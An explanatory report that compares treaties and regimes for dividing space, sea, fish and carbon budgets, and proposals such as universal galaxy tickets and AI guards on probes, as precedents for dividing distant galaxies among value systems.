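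Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bans national appropriation and sets no limit on distance, so it covers other galaxies. Governments that wanted to divide the galaxies among themselves would have to amend the treaty or give a year's notice and leave it. It is less clear whether a church or a private person could own a galaxy, since Article II mentions only national appropriation. But Article VI makes governments responsible for what their citizens and companies do in space, and a title to a galaxy would be worth little unless some government upheld it. Under Article VIII, people who land a probe still own it, but the treaty gives them no right to the ground underneath.

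The Moon Agreement of 1979 closes this gap. Article 11 bars any state, organisation or person from owning any part of the Moon or its resources "in place". It calls the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind" and commits the parties to set up a system for sharing the benefits once mining is about to become feasible. That system must give special consideration to the needs of developing countries and to the efforts of countries that helped explore the Moon. Need and contribution would often favour different countries, and the treaty doesn't explain how to weigh them. The agreement applies only within the solar system.

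Only 17 countries were parties to the Moon Agreement in January 2025, according to the United Nations' list, *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*. The United States, Russia and China were not among them. Saudi Arabia left in January 2024. According to McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*, it was the first state to withdraw from a UN space treaty, and it gave notice less than six months after signing the Artemis Accords.

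### Taking the ice but not the crater

In 2020, the United States and seven other countries launched the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring space. The Accords had 76 signatories by September 2026 (NASA, 2026). The Space Review's *Space mining* explains that they interpret the Outer Space Treaty to mean that extracting resources doesn't in itself count as national appropriation. Under this interpretation, a company could own the ice it takes from a lunar crater without owning the crater.

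The distinction makes sense for a few tonnes of ice, but not when a company mines an asteroid until nothing is left, because the company then has everything an owner could have had. Someone could likewise turn all the matter in a galaxy into computers without ever claiming the galaxy. If governments applied this reading beyond the solar system, Article II would do little to stop the first group to arrive from taking everything.

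In 2021, a UN committee set up a working group to draft principles for the use of space resources, with a work plan that runs from 2022 to 2027. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (July 2025), by the group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed, separates the points that have broad support from those in dispute. Points with broad support include peaceful use, safety and free access to all areas. The disputed points include whether extraction counts as appropriation, whether a country may declare a temporary safety zone around its mine, and whether to develop rules for sharing benefits.

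The disagreements follow national interests fairly closely. The Space Review reports that the United States sees no need for a comprehensive international framework. Norway and Austria want to learn from the deep-seabed rules, and Belgium wants guarantees that all countries will share the profits. In the United Nations' *Outer Space*, an automatic transcript of an April 2026 meeting, the chair reports the group planned to circulate a consolidated draft by early September and seek consensus by 2027. A delegate at the same session, evidently from the United States, said countries "do not need further legally binding agreements" on the fundamental issues, according to another United Nations transcript. Even if the group succeeds, it will produce only recommendations.

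### Satellites that nobody built

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator stays over the same spot on Earth, which makes this *geostationary* orbit well suited to broadcasting. Satellites too close together interfere with each other if they use the same frequencies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, keeps them apart, mostly by a first-come rule. Once a government files a plan for a satellite, governments that file later have to avoid interfering with it. The operator normally has seven years to start using the frequencies.

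This rule favours countries with a space industry. In the 1970s, developing countries worried that the best positions would be gone before they could afford a satellite, so the ITU also adopted plans that reserve capacity for everyone. A 1988 plan gives every member state at least one orbital position, with 800 megahertz of frequencies in each direction, so India gets the same basic entitlement as San Marino. Because both systems are still in use, the countries that arrived first gained most of the capacity, while latecomers are still guaranteed a modest amount.

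Reserved capacity can sit idle for decades while other operators could use it. This is a real drawback for satellites, but reserving galaxies for that long would waste very little, because they become unreachable so slowly. The ITU's approach might therefore work better for galaxies than for orbits.

A worse problem with the first-come rule is that governments can claim far more than they use, because filing a plan costs far less than building a satellite. In the late 1980s Tonga, which had no satellites, filed for 16 geostationary positions. It ended up with about half a dozen after other countries objected, and leased some to foreign companies. In 2021 Rwanda filed for about 327,000 satellites. Falle and colleagues (2023) found in *One million (paper) satellites* that governments had filed for more than a million between 2017 and 2022, when fewer than 10,000 were operating.

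The ITU responded in 2019 with deadlines for large constellations. It reduces an operator's rights unless the operator launches a tenth of its satellites within two years after the original seven-year limit, half within five years and all of them within seven.

Similar deadlines for galaxies would stop people from claiming millions they never meant to use. But they would also make everyone hurry to launch probes, and they would be unfair to conservationists, who could lose their share for leaving galaxies untouched.

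In 1976 a group of equatorial countries tried a different basis, claiming the parts of the geostationary orbit above their own territory. Colombia still maintains its claim. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* records a declaration from March 2024 that Colombia's segment of the orbit "is part of Colombia". (The database lists it under the Moon Agreement, probably by mistake, since Colombia isn't on the UN's list of parties.) The claim has made no practical difference, because other countries never accepted it and Colombia can't keep their satellites out.

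### Two hundred miles from the coast

Coastal countries had much more success in claiming the sea's resources. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives each of them an exclusive economic zone extending up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, where it alone controls the fish, oil and minerals. These zones cover more than a third of the ocean, and fishing fleets catch roughly nine tenths of the world's marine fish in them.

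Countries with long coastlines or scattered islands gained the most. The United States and France each have a zone of more than 10 million square kilometres, and over nine tenths of the French zone surrounds overseas territories, most of which France acquired as colonies. More than 40 landlocked countries got no zone. The convention gives them a right to share in surplus fish from their neighbours' zones, but only on terms they negotiate with those neighbours.

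The division of the sea took no account of population. Kiribati, a Pacific island country, has about 3.4 million square kilometres of sea for some 130,000 people, or 26 square kilometres each. Bangladesh has about 119,000 square kilometres for more than 170 million people, or 700 square metres each. Kiribati therefore has nearly 40,000 times as much sea per person as Bangladesh.

The rule also makes tiny islands extremely valuable. Two hundred nautical miles is 370.4 kilometres, so an isolated islet far from any other coast produces a zone of

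$$\pi \times 370.4^2 \approx 431{,}000 \text{ km}^2$$

which is almost the size of Sweden. Article 121 denies a zone to rocks that "cannot sustain human habitation or economic life of their own", but governments disagree about which islands fail this test. Japan has encased the remains of Okinotorishima, a Pacific reef with only two small outcrops above water at high tide, in concrete and claims a full zone around it. China and South Korea object. Equal shares for value systems would create the same kind of dispute over which views qualify.

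Exclusive economic zones give coastal countries rights to the fish even 300 kilometres from shore. The rule is practical because a coastline is easy to measure and coastal countries were already best able to patrol those waters, though living near the sea seems a weak reason for owning fish so far away. The zones have lasted, and even the United States, which never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, claims one and respects other countries' zones.

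### Sharing the deep seabed

The Law of the Sea Convention makes the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its minerals, the common heritage of mankind. Article 140 calls on the International Seabed Authority, an organisation of the convention's members, to arrange equitable sharing of the money from mining.

Rich countries disliked the convention's original terms, which provided for an "Enterprise", a mining company that the Authority would own and whose proceeds would go to poorer countries. O'Brien's *Beyond UNISPACE* describes how governments changed these terms in a second agreement in 1994. Under it, poorer countries have to get mining technology on commercial terms, and a 15-member committee has to reach consensus before the Authority can decide how to use its income. Most rich countries then joined, though the United States still hasn't. The revision saved the seabed system, mainly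 by giving more to the countries that could do without it. O'Brien recommends a similar addition to rescue the Moon Agreement.

The Authority has yet to adopt a formula for sharing the money. Its finance committee has considered population and income per person as criteria, with larger payments for poorer countries. It has also considered putting the money into a common fund for research and other purposes that benefit everyone. One simple formula with both criteria gives country $i$ the share

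$$s_i = \frac{p_i\,y_i^{-\eta}}{\sum_j p_j\,y_j^{-\eta}}$$

where $p_i$ is its population, $y_i$ is its income per person and $\eta$ measures how strongly the formula favours the poor. Suppose two countries have 100 million people each, with incomes of \$50,000 and \$5,000 per person:

| Value of $\eta$ | Richer country | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (population only) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 76% |
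| 1 | 9% | 91% |

Members can agree that sharing should be equitable without agreeing on $\eta$, and the choice of $\eta$ can change the poorer country's share by up to 41 percentage points. Small countries have a different worry, which is that dividing revenue by population alone would leave them very little. If mining brought in \$100 million a year and the Authority divided it that way, a country of 10,000 people would get about \$125, while India would get about \$18 million. Equal payments to each of the roughly 170 members would give both about \$590,000.

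So far there are no proceeds to divide, because no company has mined the international seabed commercially. The Authority's members ended their July 2025 session without agreeing on mining regulations, and about 40 governments want a ban or a pause. Meanwhile, the United States has started its own process under a 1980 law. In January 2026 its ocean agency issued a rule that lets companies apply for exploration and mining rights together, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has applied to mine in the Pacific. If the firm goes ahead with only American permission, the convention's members may get no share of the proceeds.

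Governments avoided some of these difficulties in the High Seas Treaty, which entered into force on 17 January 2026. It covers, among other things, the genetic material of marine organisms from international waters, which companies might use to develop drugs. Tracing a profitable drug back to a particular sponge could be nearly impossible. Developed countries that join therefore pay a fixed amount into a fund, initially half of what they contribute to the treaty's ordinary budget, whether or not anyone makes a profit. These payments are easy to administer but have little to do with what the resource turns out to be worth. The treaty also leaves seabed mining to the Authority and fishing quotas to existing organisations, so it doesn't redistribute resources that other bodies already control.

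### Rewarding past use

*Grandfathering* means dividing future entitlements in proportion to past use or possession. The term comes from laws in the American South that excused men from voting tests if their grandfathers had been able to vote. In practice, these laws exempted white men.

The European Union has used grandfathering for fish since 1983. Each year governments set a total catch for each stock, and each country gets a fixed percentage of it. The percentages depend mainly on what each fleet caught between 1973 and 1978, with adjustments for regions that rely heavily on fishing and for fleets that had lost access to distant waters. In the English Channel this gave France about 84% of the cod and Britain about 9%, partly because many British boats had fished off Iceland instead.

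Spain had one of Europe's largest fishing fleets but joined the European Community only in 1986, after the other members had fixed their shares of the catch. Some Spanish owners got around this by registering their boats in Britain and fishing from the British quota. Britain tried to stop them with a law in 1988, but the European Court of Justice ruled that Britain couldn't require owners to be British. If the universe were divided among value systems, people might similarly join a view because it had a generous share, provided it accepted new members.

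The percentages have hardly changed in more than forty years, since raising one country's would mean lowering another's. Only Britain's departure from the EU forced a large revision. Under the 2020 trade agreement, the EU gradually gave up a quarter of the value of its catch in British waters. In 2025, Britain agreed to let European boats keep fishing there until 2038.

Carbon dioxide shows more clearly how much a country's share depends on whether a resource is divided by past use or equally per person. Suppose the world can emit another 1,000 billion tonnes, which is roughly the budget for an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C. The United States produces about 13% of current fossil emissions and has 4% of the world's people, so it would get about 130 billion tonnes if shares followed current emissions and about 40 billion if they were equal per person. India produces about 8% of emissions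 and has nearly 18% of the people, so its share would rise from about 80 billion tonnes under the first rule to nearly 180 billion under the second.

| Basis | United States (billion tonnes) | India (billion tonnes) | Per American (tonnes) | Per Indian (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current emissions | 129 | 84 | 379 | 58 |
| Equal shares per person | 41 | 177 | 122 | 122 |
| Equal shares, counting emissions since 1850 | −314 | 432 | −920 | 298 |

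With equal shares, the United States would use up its budget in less than nine years at its present rate, while India's would last about 55. The last row adds past emissions, roughly 1,800 billion tonnes, to the total and then subtracts what each country has already emitted from its share. The United States is already far over its limit on that basis.

Defenders of grandfathering point out that people have built homes and factories assuming they could keep using energy, and that sudden cuts would be very costly. This is a good reason to change gradually, but not to give Americans more than six times as much as Indians indefinitely. Grandfathering can also reward people for using more before the reference period.

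No agreement has divided a global carbon budget on either basis. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 came closest to grandfathering, because it set limits for rich countries as percentages of their past emissions, usually from 1990. Russia's limit was its 1990 level, but its economy had since collapsed, so it received a large surplus without having to cut anything. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada left it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target, and the targets need not add up to any fixed total.

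Nobody has used a distant galaxy, so there is no past use to reward. A government that wanted to apply grandfathering to the universe would need a substitute for past use, such as present wealth or territory on Earth.

### How far the comparison holds

The parties to all these agreements were states, and dividing resources among states is easier than dividing them among value systems. A state has a government that can sign a treaty, and usually a territory that others recognise. If everyone in France became Buddhist, France would keep its fishing quotas and its stretch of sea. These agreements are decent evidence about dividing resources by geography, past use or power, but very little evidence about dividing them by what people believe. Italy's church tax and Dutch broadcasting are smaller but more relevant cases.

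It can be hard to decide how many parties to count, even when the parties are states. In 1945 the Soviet Union obtained separate seats in the United Nations for Ukraine and Belarus, which it controlled, and so had three votes. When it broke up, each of the fifteen resulting countries could have its own place in the ITU's plan. Existing states can limit the number of new states by refusing to recognise them, and a new state normally needs land and people, which a new value system does not.

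None of these agreements divides its resource by headcount. The closest is the population criterion that the Seabed Authority has considered. This suggests that people who favour equal portions shouldn't expect ordinary diplomacy to produce them. It doesn't show that dividing by headcount is unfair, because the negotiators represented governments and had little reason to propose a rule that would leave most of those governments worse off. The United States stayed out of the Moon Agreement, the Law of the Sea Convention and the Kyoto Protocol, and nobody could make it join.

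The chance to renegotiate or withdraw also made these agreements easier to accept. Governments rewrote the seabed rules twelve years after adopting them, and any party can leave the Outer Space Treaty. A country that signs a bad deal can usually hope to improve it later, but settled galaxies would be very hard to take back. Negotiators who knew a division was permanent would probably bargain much harder over it, and some might refuse to sign.

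Timing may matter just as much. Governments froze the Antarctic claims and banned national appropriation in space when nobody could make much money from either place. But coastal waters and fish stocks were already valuable when governments divided them, and most of the benefits went to countries that were already using them or could easily control them. This fits the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. Starting early isn't enough, though, because the Moon Agreement also came long before anyone could mine the Moon, and most countries still declined to join it.

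Early agreements are also untested until somebody wants to break them. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty has lasted almost sixty years, but no country could have occupied much of the Moon in that time. The Antarctic mining ban has survived partly because digging through kilometres of ice would cost more than the minerals are worth. A treaty on galaxies could seem just as secure until the first probes were ready to launch.

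## Can several bases be combined in one rule?

The ITU gives most satellite positions to whichever government files first, but it also reserves some capacity for every country. People could likewise divide some galaxies on one basis and the rest on another, or they could average the shares that different bases give.

### Minimum shares and square roots

In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 600 hold view A, 300 hold B, 20 hold C and 80 hold D. One way to protect views with few adherents is to give each view 5% of the galaxies and divide the other 80% in proportion to headcount. Another is to make each view's share proportional to the square root of its number of adherents.

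| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 60% | 30% | 2% | 8% |
| 5% minimum, the rest by headcount | 53% | 29% | 6.6% | 11.4% |
| Square root of adherents | 44.3% | 31.4% | 8.1% | 16.2% |

C's share more than triples with the minimum and quadruples with square roots. The minimum is meant to protect C, but it could give B's adherents a reason to fight. They could expect to get 30% by going to war, which is exactly their share under a headcount, and the minimum lowers that share by one percentage point.

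Both rules also reward views for splitting into sects. If the minimum is $m$ and a view has a fraction $f$ of all people, each extra sect raises its total share by $m(1-f)$. C's adherents would gain 4.9 percentage points by dividing into two sects, and A's would gain 2. Once there are twenty views, the minimums use up every galaxy. Officials could limit this gain by dividing a fixed 20% equally among the views, however many there are. The shares in the example would stay the same, but C's adherents could never get more than 21.6%. This version is a weighted average of equal shares and shares proportional to headcount, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

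The square-root rule has no such limit. If A's adherents split into two groups of 300, their combined share would rise from 44% to 53%. If each founded a separate sect, it would rise to 95%. As shown earlier, only scores proportional to headcount avoid this.

Square roots have a better justification in voting. Lionel Penrose pointed out in 1946 that in a country of $n$ voters, one person's chance of deciding a close vote is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If each country casts a block vote in an international assembly, weights proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ give people in large and small countries about the same influence. But once each view has its own galaxies, nobody needs block votes to decide what happens in them.

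### Giving each basis its own job

A weighted average of several bases also averages their faults, so it might be better to use each basis for what it does well. Bargaining power shows which divisions a group would refuse, and a headcount treats people as equals. Headcount could therefore set the weights in the bargaining formula. Each view would get the share its adherents would expect from fighting, plus a part of what peace saves in proportion to their number. In the example, the views would expect 15%, 30%, 1% and 4% from war. Dividing the 50% that peace saves by headcount brings them to 45%, 45%, 2% and 8%. Nobody would rather fight, and a view gains nothing by splitting into sects if the sects also divide its chance of winning. But B's adherents get one and a half times what a headcount would give them because they have the strongest army, and they could gain more by enlarging it.

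Near and distant resources could also be divided on different bases. Suppose that holdings determine shares of the Milky Way and a headcount determines shares of everything else. The headcount then divides nearly all the stars, but people with ordinary wants may care mostly about the Milky Way. If A's adherents have 20% of the holdings and 60% of the headcount, and value all the near resources at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, as in Nardo's model, they get $100 \times 0.2 + 0.6 = 20.6$. Swapping the bases would give them $100 \times 0.6 + 0.2 = 60.2$. They could make up the difference by trading only if the owners of the near resources preferred distant galaxies.

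### A ticket for everyone

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* contains the most detailed recent proposal that mixes bases. In this scenario, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, and "the least bad plan we currently know of". According to Astral Codex Ten, the team left the division of space to an epilogue and a supplement because it worried that Washington policymakers would find galaxy auctions too weird.

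In *AI 2040 Plan A*, everyone gets a ticket to part of the universe. A commenter in the forum discussion estimates the expected size of each part at a ten-billionth of the total, or about two galaxies. People may sell their tickets, though the team considers making them wait first. The epilogue also describes a plan to give 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically, and laws would ban slavery and torture everywhere.

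The tickets are first divided by headcount. Letting people sell them makes wealth a basis too, because the rich can buy more, and the reward for altruism adds past conduct.

If 1% of 8 billion people qualified for that reward and shared 2 billion galaxies, each would get 25 in addition to an ordinary portion of about two. With that much on offer, millions of people would try to look altruistic. A critic of the epilogue expects people to game any measure of altruism, and thinks that those who fear a permanent underclass will mostly try to get rich instead. Officials could count only what people did before July 2026, but then the reward wouldn't encourage anyone to behave better during the transition.

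The commenter who estimated the size of the tickets also objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Someone replied that tolerance has worked better than religious war, and that settlers would be unlikely to keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years. But another participant pointed out that believers could tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and that the practice could spread as people competed to seem devout. Past changes in religion may therefore be a poor guide to how long a dogma would last.

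One of the scenario's creators wrote in *AI 2040 Plan A* that AI systems should mostly settle these questions, and that the epilogue illustrates what a solution might look like. Leaving the questions to AI systems would postpone the choice of a basis, but people would still have to agree on whose wishes those systems should consider.

### Should people be able to sell their galaxies?

The critic of the epilogue argues that free sale of tickets would let the old distribution of wealth determine the new one, even though everyone starts with an equal ticket. If people can exchange tickets for assets on Earth, someone who made a fortune before the transition can use it to buy a large part of the universe. *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, the founder of Situational Awareness, said he was already saving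 to do this.

The commenter who worried about fanatics doubts this, because many people would want to keep their tickets and there might not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of them. But a shortage of money could mean that tickets sell for a low price. If today's millionaires spent half their wealth on the tickets of the 82% of people who own less than \$100,000, they could pay about \$16,000 for each, nearly twice what the average seller owns. In the scenario, though, the sellers would have a dividend of over a million dollars a year and much less need to sell. The buyers would be richer too, so it is hard to predict how many tickets would be sold.

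The critic compares the tickets to the vouchers that Russia used to privatise state companies. From October 1992, the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles to exchange for company shares or sell. Many sold theirs cheaply, often for less than \$20, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry.

The comparison is only partly right. In most companies, managers and workers got a majority of the shares on special terms for insiders. Some of the largest fortunes came from a separate scheme in 1995, when the government gave banks stakes in a dozen major companies as security for loans. It never repaid the loans, and the banks mostly sold the stakes to themselves or their allies at low prices. A ban on selling vouchers wouldn't have prevented that.

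Czechoslovakia forbade people to sell their vouchers but let them entrust the vouchers to investment funds. The funds collected about 70% of the vouchers in the first round, and some managers then stripped companies of their assets. People who couldn't sell their galaxies might similarly hand control of them to a few managers. Letting owners dismiss a manager at any time would help, as long as the manager hadn't already used up the galaxies.

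The critic would forbid people to sell their galaxies, pledge them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years, and points out that countries already ban organ sales. This ban would make it much harder to buy up the universe, but it would also prevent trades that help everyone, such as exchanging near resources for distant ones in Nardo's model. A narrower rule could let people exchange galaxies for other galaxies but not for money or property on Earth. Buyers would probably try to pay secretly, and officials would have to catch them.

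Another objection is that galaxies their owners couldn't sell would go unused. The critic replies that nearly everyone would find some use for one, such as mining it and sending the output home. The expansion of space makes that impossible for most galaxies, because a round trip can go only half as far as a one-way trip, and only an eighth of the reachable galaxies are that close. Owners of the rest would have a use for them only if they wanted something done in the galaxy itself.

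One commenter on the critique argued that a ban on sales also wouldn't stop the very rich from using their property to take more from everyone else. Another thought voters might come to accept massive redistribution, which the critic had ruled out.

### Handing out galaxies shell by shell

The AI Futures Project also considers handing out 10% of resources at the start, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium and so on. If the intervals kept growing tenfold, the tenth instalment would come after 10 billion years. By then, most of the affectable universe would be out of reach.

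The critic suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light years now, and each further shell of 1,000 light years later, through a competition or a civic process. Wealth could influence the first allocation if politics required it. That first region has roughly 10 million stars out of at least $10^{21}$, so people with linear views would lose very little. People with ordinary wants might lose more, since the region contains the Earth.

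Working outwards has a serious drawback, because the most distant galaxies slip out of reach first. If officials allocated one shell a century, they would need more than a billion years to reach the edge and would lose roughly a quarter of the total before they got there. They would do better to start the later rounds at the outer edge and work inwards. The outermost shell, which contains around 3,600 galaxies, takes about 900 years to slip away. Officials could therefore allocate one shell every 900 years and lose almost nothing, if probes can travel at nearly the speed of light.

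If later rounds were competitions, the winners of one could use the resources they won to make themselves smarter and win the next. The critic suggests adjusting the later competitions to keep them fair, but doesn't work out how.

### A guard on every probe

The AI Futures Project suggests that every probe could carry a superintelligent AI guard to enforce property rights, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea. News of an invasion would spread too slowly for anyone to punish the invaders, so each guard would have to prevent invasions. It would remain more powerful than anyone else in its colony, monitor industry and computers, and stop any new probe from leaving without a copy of the guard on board.

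The guards would enforce a short list of rules against seizing other people's property, destroying the universe and causing astronomical suffering. They could also enforce trades. Someone on Earth who wanted simulated copies of himself might pay a person in the Andromeda galaxy to run them. He couldn't easily tell from Earth whether the computers were running his copies or something else, but a guard in Andromeda could check.

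Forethought wants these guards to be 100% reliable. With even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per galaxy, they would probably fail in about 20 of the 20 billion galaxies. One failure could be catastrophic if physics allows someone to start a bubble of "vacuum decay", which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If all the guards had the same design, they could all have the same bug. Using several designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one was faulty.

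People might also choose bad rules and be unable to change them, and the surveillance could help a tyrant. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only the narrow rules.

The guards would also affect the bargaining over shares. If war is impossible, the parties need some other disagreement point, meaning the outcome if talks fail. On Earth it could be present property rights, but nobody has property rights in distant galaxies, so whoever wrote the guards' rules would have to decide what happens to those galaxies without a deal. A country that expected to win a war might also refuse to accept guards.

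### Universal benefit, magnanimity and continuity

Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn propose three criteria for allocating the benefits of superintelligence in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020). Universal benefit requires giving everyone alive at the transition some share, as compensation for the risk others imposed on them. Magnanimity means fulfilling a wide range of satiable values once that takes only a tiny fraction of resources, as long as the main objection to them is the resources they use. Continuity means keeping enough order for people to make agreements and rely on them, and preventing wealth from becoming far more concentrated, or changing hands far more, than the present social contract implies.

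Guaranteeing each person a minimum share would satisfy universal benefit, a reserve for satiable views would satisfy magnanimity, and respecting existing holdings would help with continuity. These aims conflict less than one might expect because the first two need so few resources. Dividing 1% of the galaxies equally among 8 billion people would give each person 2.5 billion stars. That would cover almost anything a satiable view requires, apart from unique places such as Jerusalem.

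The criteria give much less guidance on dividing the other 99% among linear views. Continuity counts against giving nearly all of it to one party, but dividing it by headcount, by average credences or by many mixtures would avoid that. The tickets in *AI 2040* satisfy universal benefit, and letting people sell them would preserve some of the existing economic order. But if a few buyers ended up with most of the universe, ownership could be far more concentrated than continuity allows.

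### Who chooses the basis?

A view's adherents will usually favour whichever basis, or mixture of bases, gives them the largest share. They might choose more impartially behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which view they hold. Suppose someone has an equal chance of being any of the 1,000 people in the example, and all four views are linear. The economist John Harsanyi thought that people in this position should maximise their expected result. With a headcount, the expected share of whichever view she turned out to hold would be

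$$0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.02^2 + 0.08^2 \approx 46\%$$

She could do even better by giving everything to A, which would raise the figure to 60%. Rawls thought people behind the veil should make the worst possible result as good as they can, so she would give each view 25%. If she instead had an equal chance of holding each view, however many people held it, every division would give her 25% on average, and Harsanyi's rule wouldn't favour any division. The veil hides people's interests, but someone still has to decide how to treat the risk and whether to count people or views.

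The parties could also bargain over which basis to use, but bargaining power would probably still determine the shares. Any basis that gives different shares from direct bargaining gives at least one party less, because the shares add up to 100%. That party would insist on bargaining over the shares themselves.

Averaging the five bases would give A 33.5%, B 36.5%, C 12.1% and D 17.9%. Equal weights can become unfair when someone adds a basis to the list. If C's adherents persuaded everyone to count two slightly different versions of equal shares as separate bases, their share would rise to about 14%. Officials would then need a way to recognise near-duplicate bases as well as near-duplicate views.

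People could vote on the weights instead. Suppose everyone votes for the basis that gives their view the largest share, and D's adherents split their votes evenly between holdings and equal shares. With one vote per person, headcount gets a weight of 0.6, holdings 0.34 and equal shares 0.06. The four views then receive 44.3%, 36.5%, 4.4% and 14.8%.

B's adherents could object that one vote per person already favours A. To answer them, people could vote repeatedly, with each view given voting weight equal to the share it got in the previous round. The shares would settle at about 35% for A, 39% for B, 7% for C and 19% for D. The result would be the same if the first round had counted dollars instead of people.

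This seems to avoid having to choose how to count the first votes, but it works only if people can't add bases to the list. If each view's adherents could propose a basis that gave them everything, each group would vote for its own basis, and the shares would stay where they started. The groups would therefore have to agree on a list beforehand, and each would want it to include bases that favour its own view.

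If the parties can't agree on a permanent rule, they could try a temporary one. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* recommends that major new institutions expire unless people reauthorise them. Its example is Intelsat, a project to build a global satellite network. Intelsat began under interim agreements. Negotiations for a permanent arrangement started after five years, and the new agreements took effect four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

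The parties could use an interim basis to hand out a small first instalment of galaxies, then negotiate again before the next. They would still have to settle in advance what happens if the interim rule expires without a replacement, since anyone who prefers that outcome could block a new agreement to get it.
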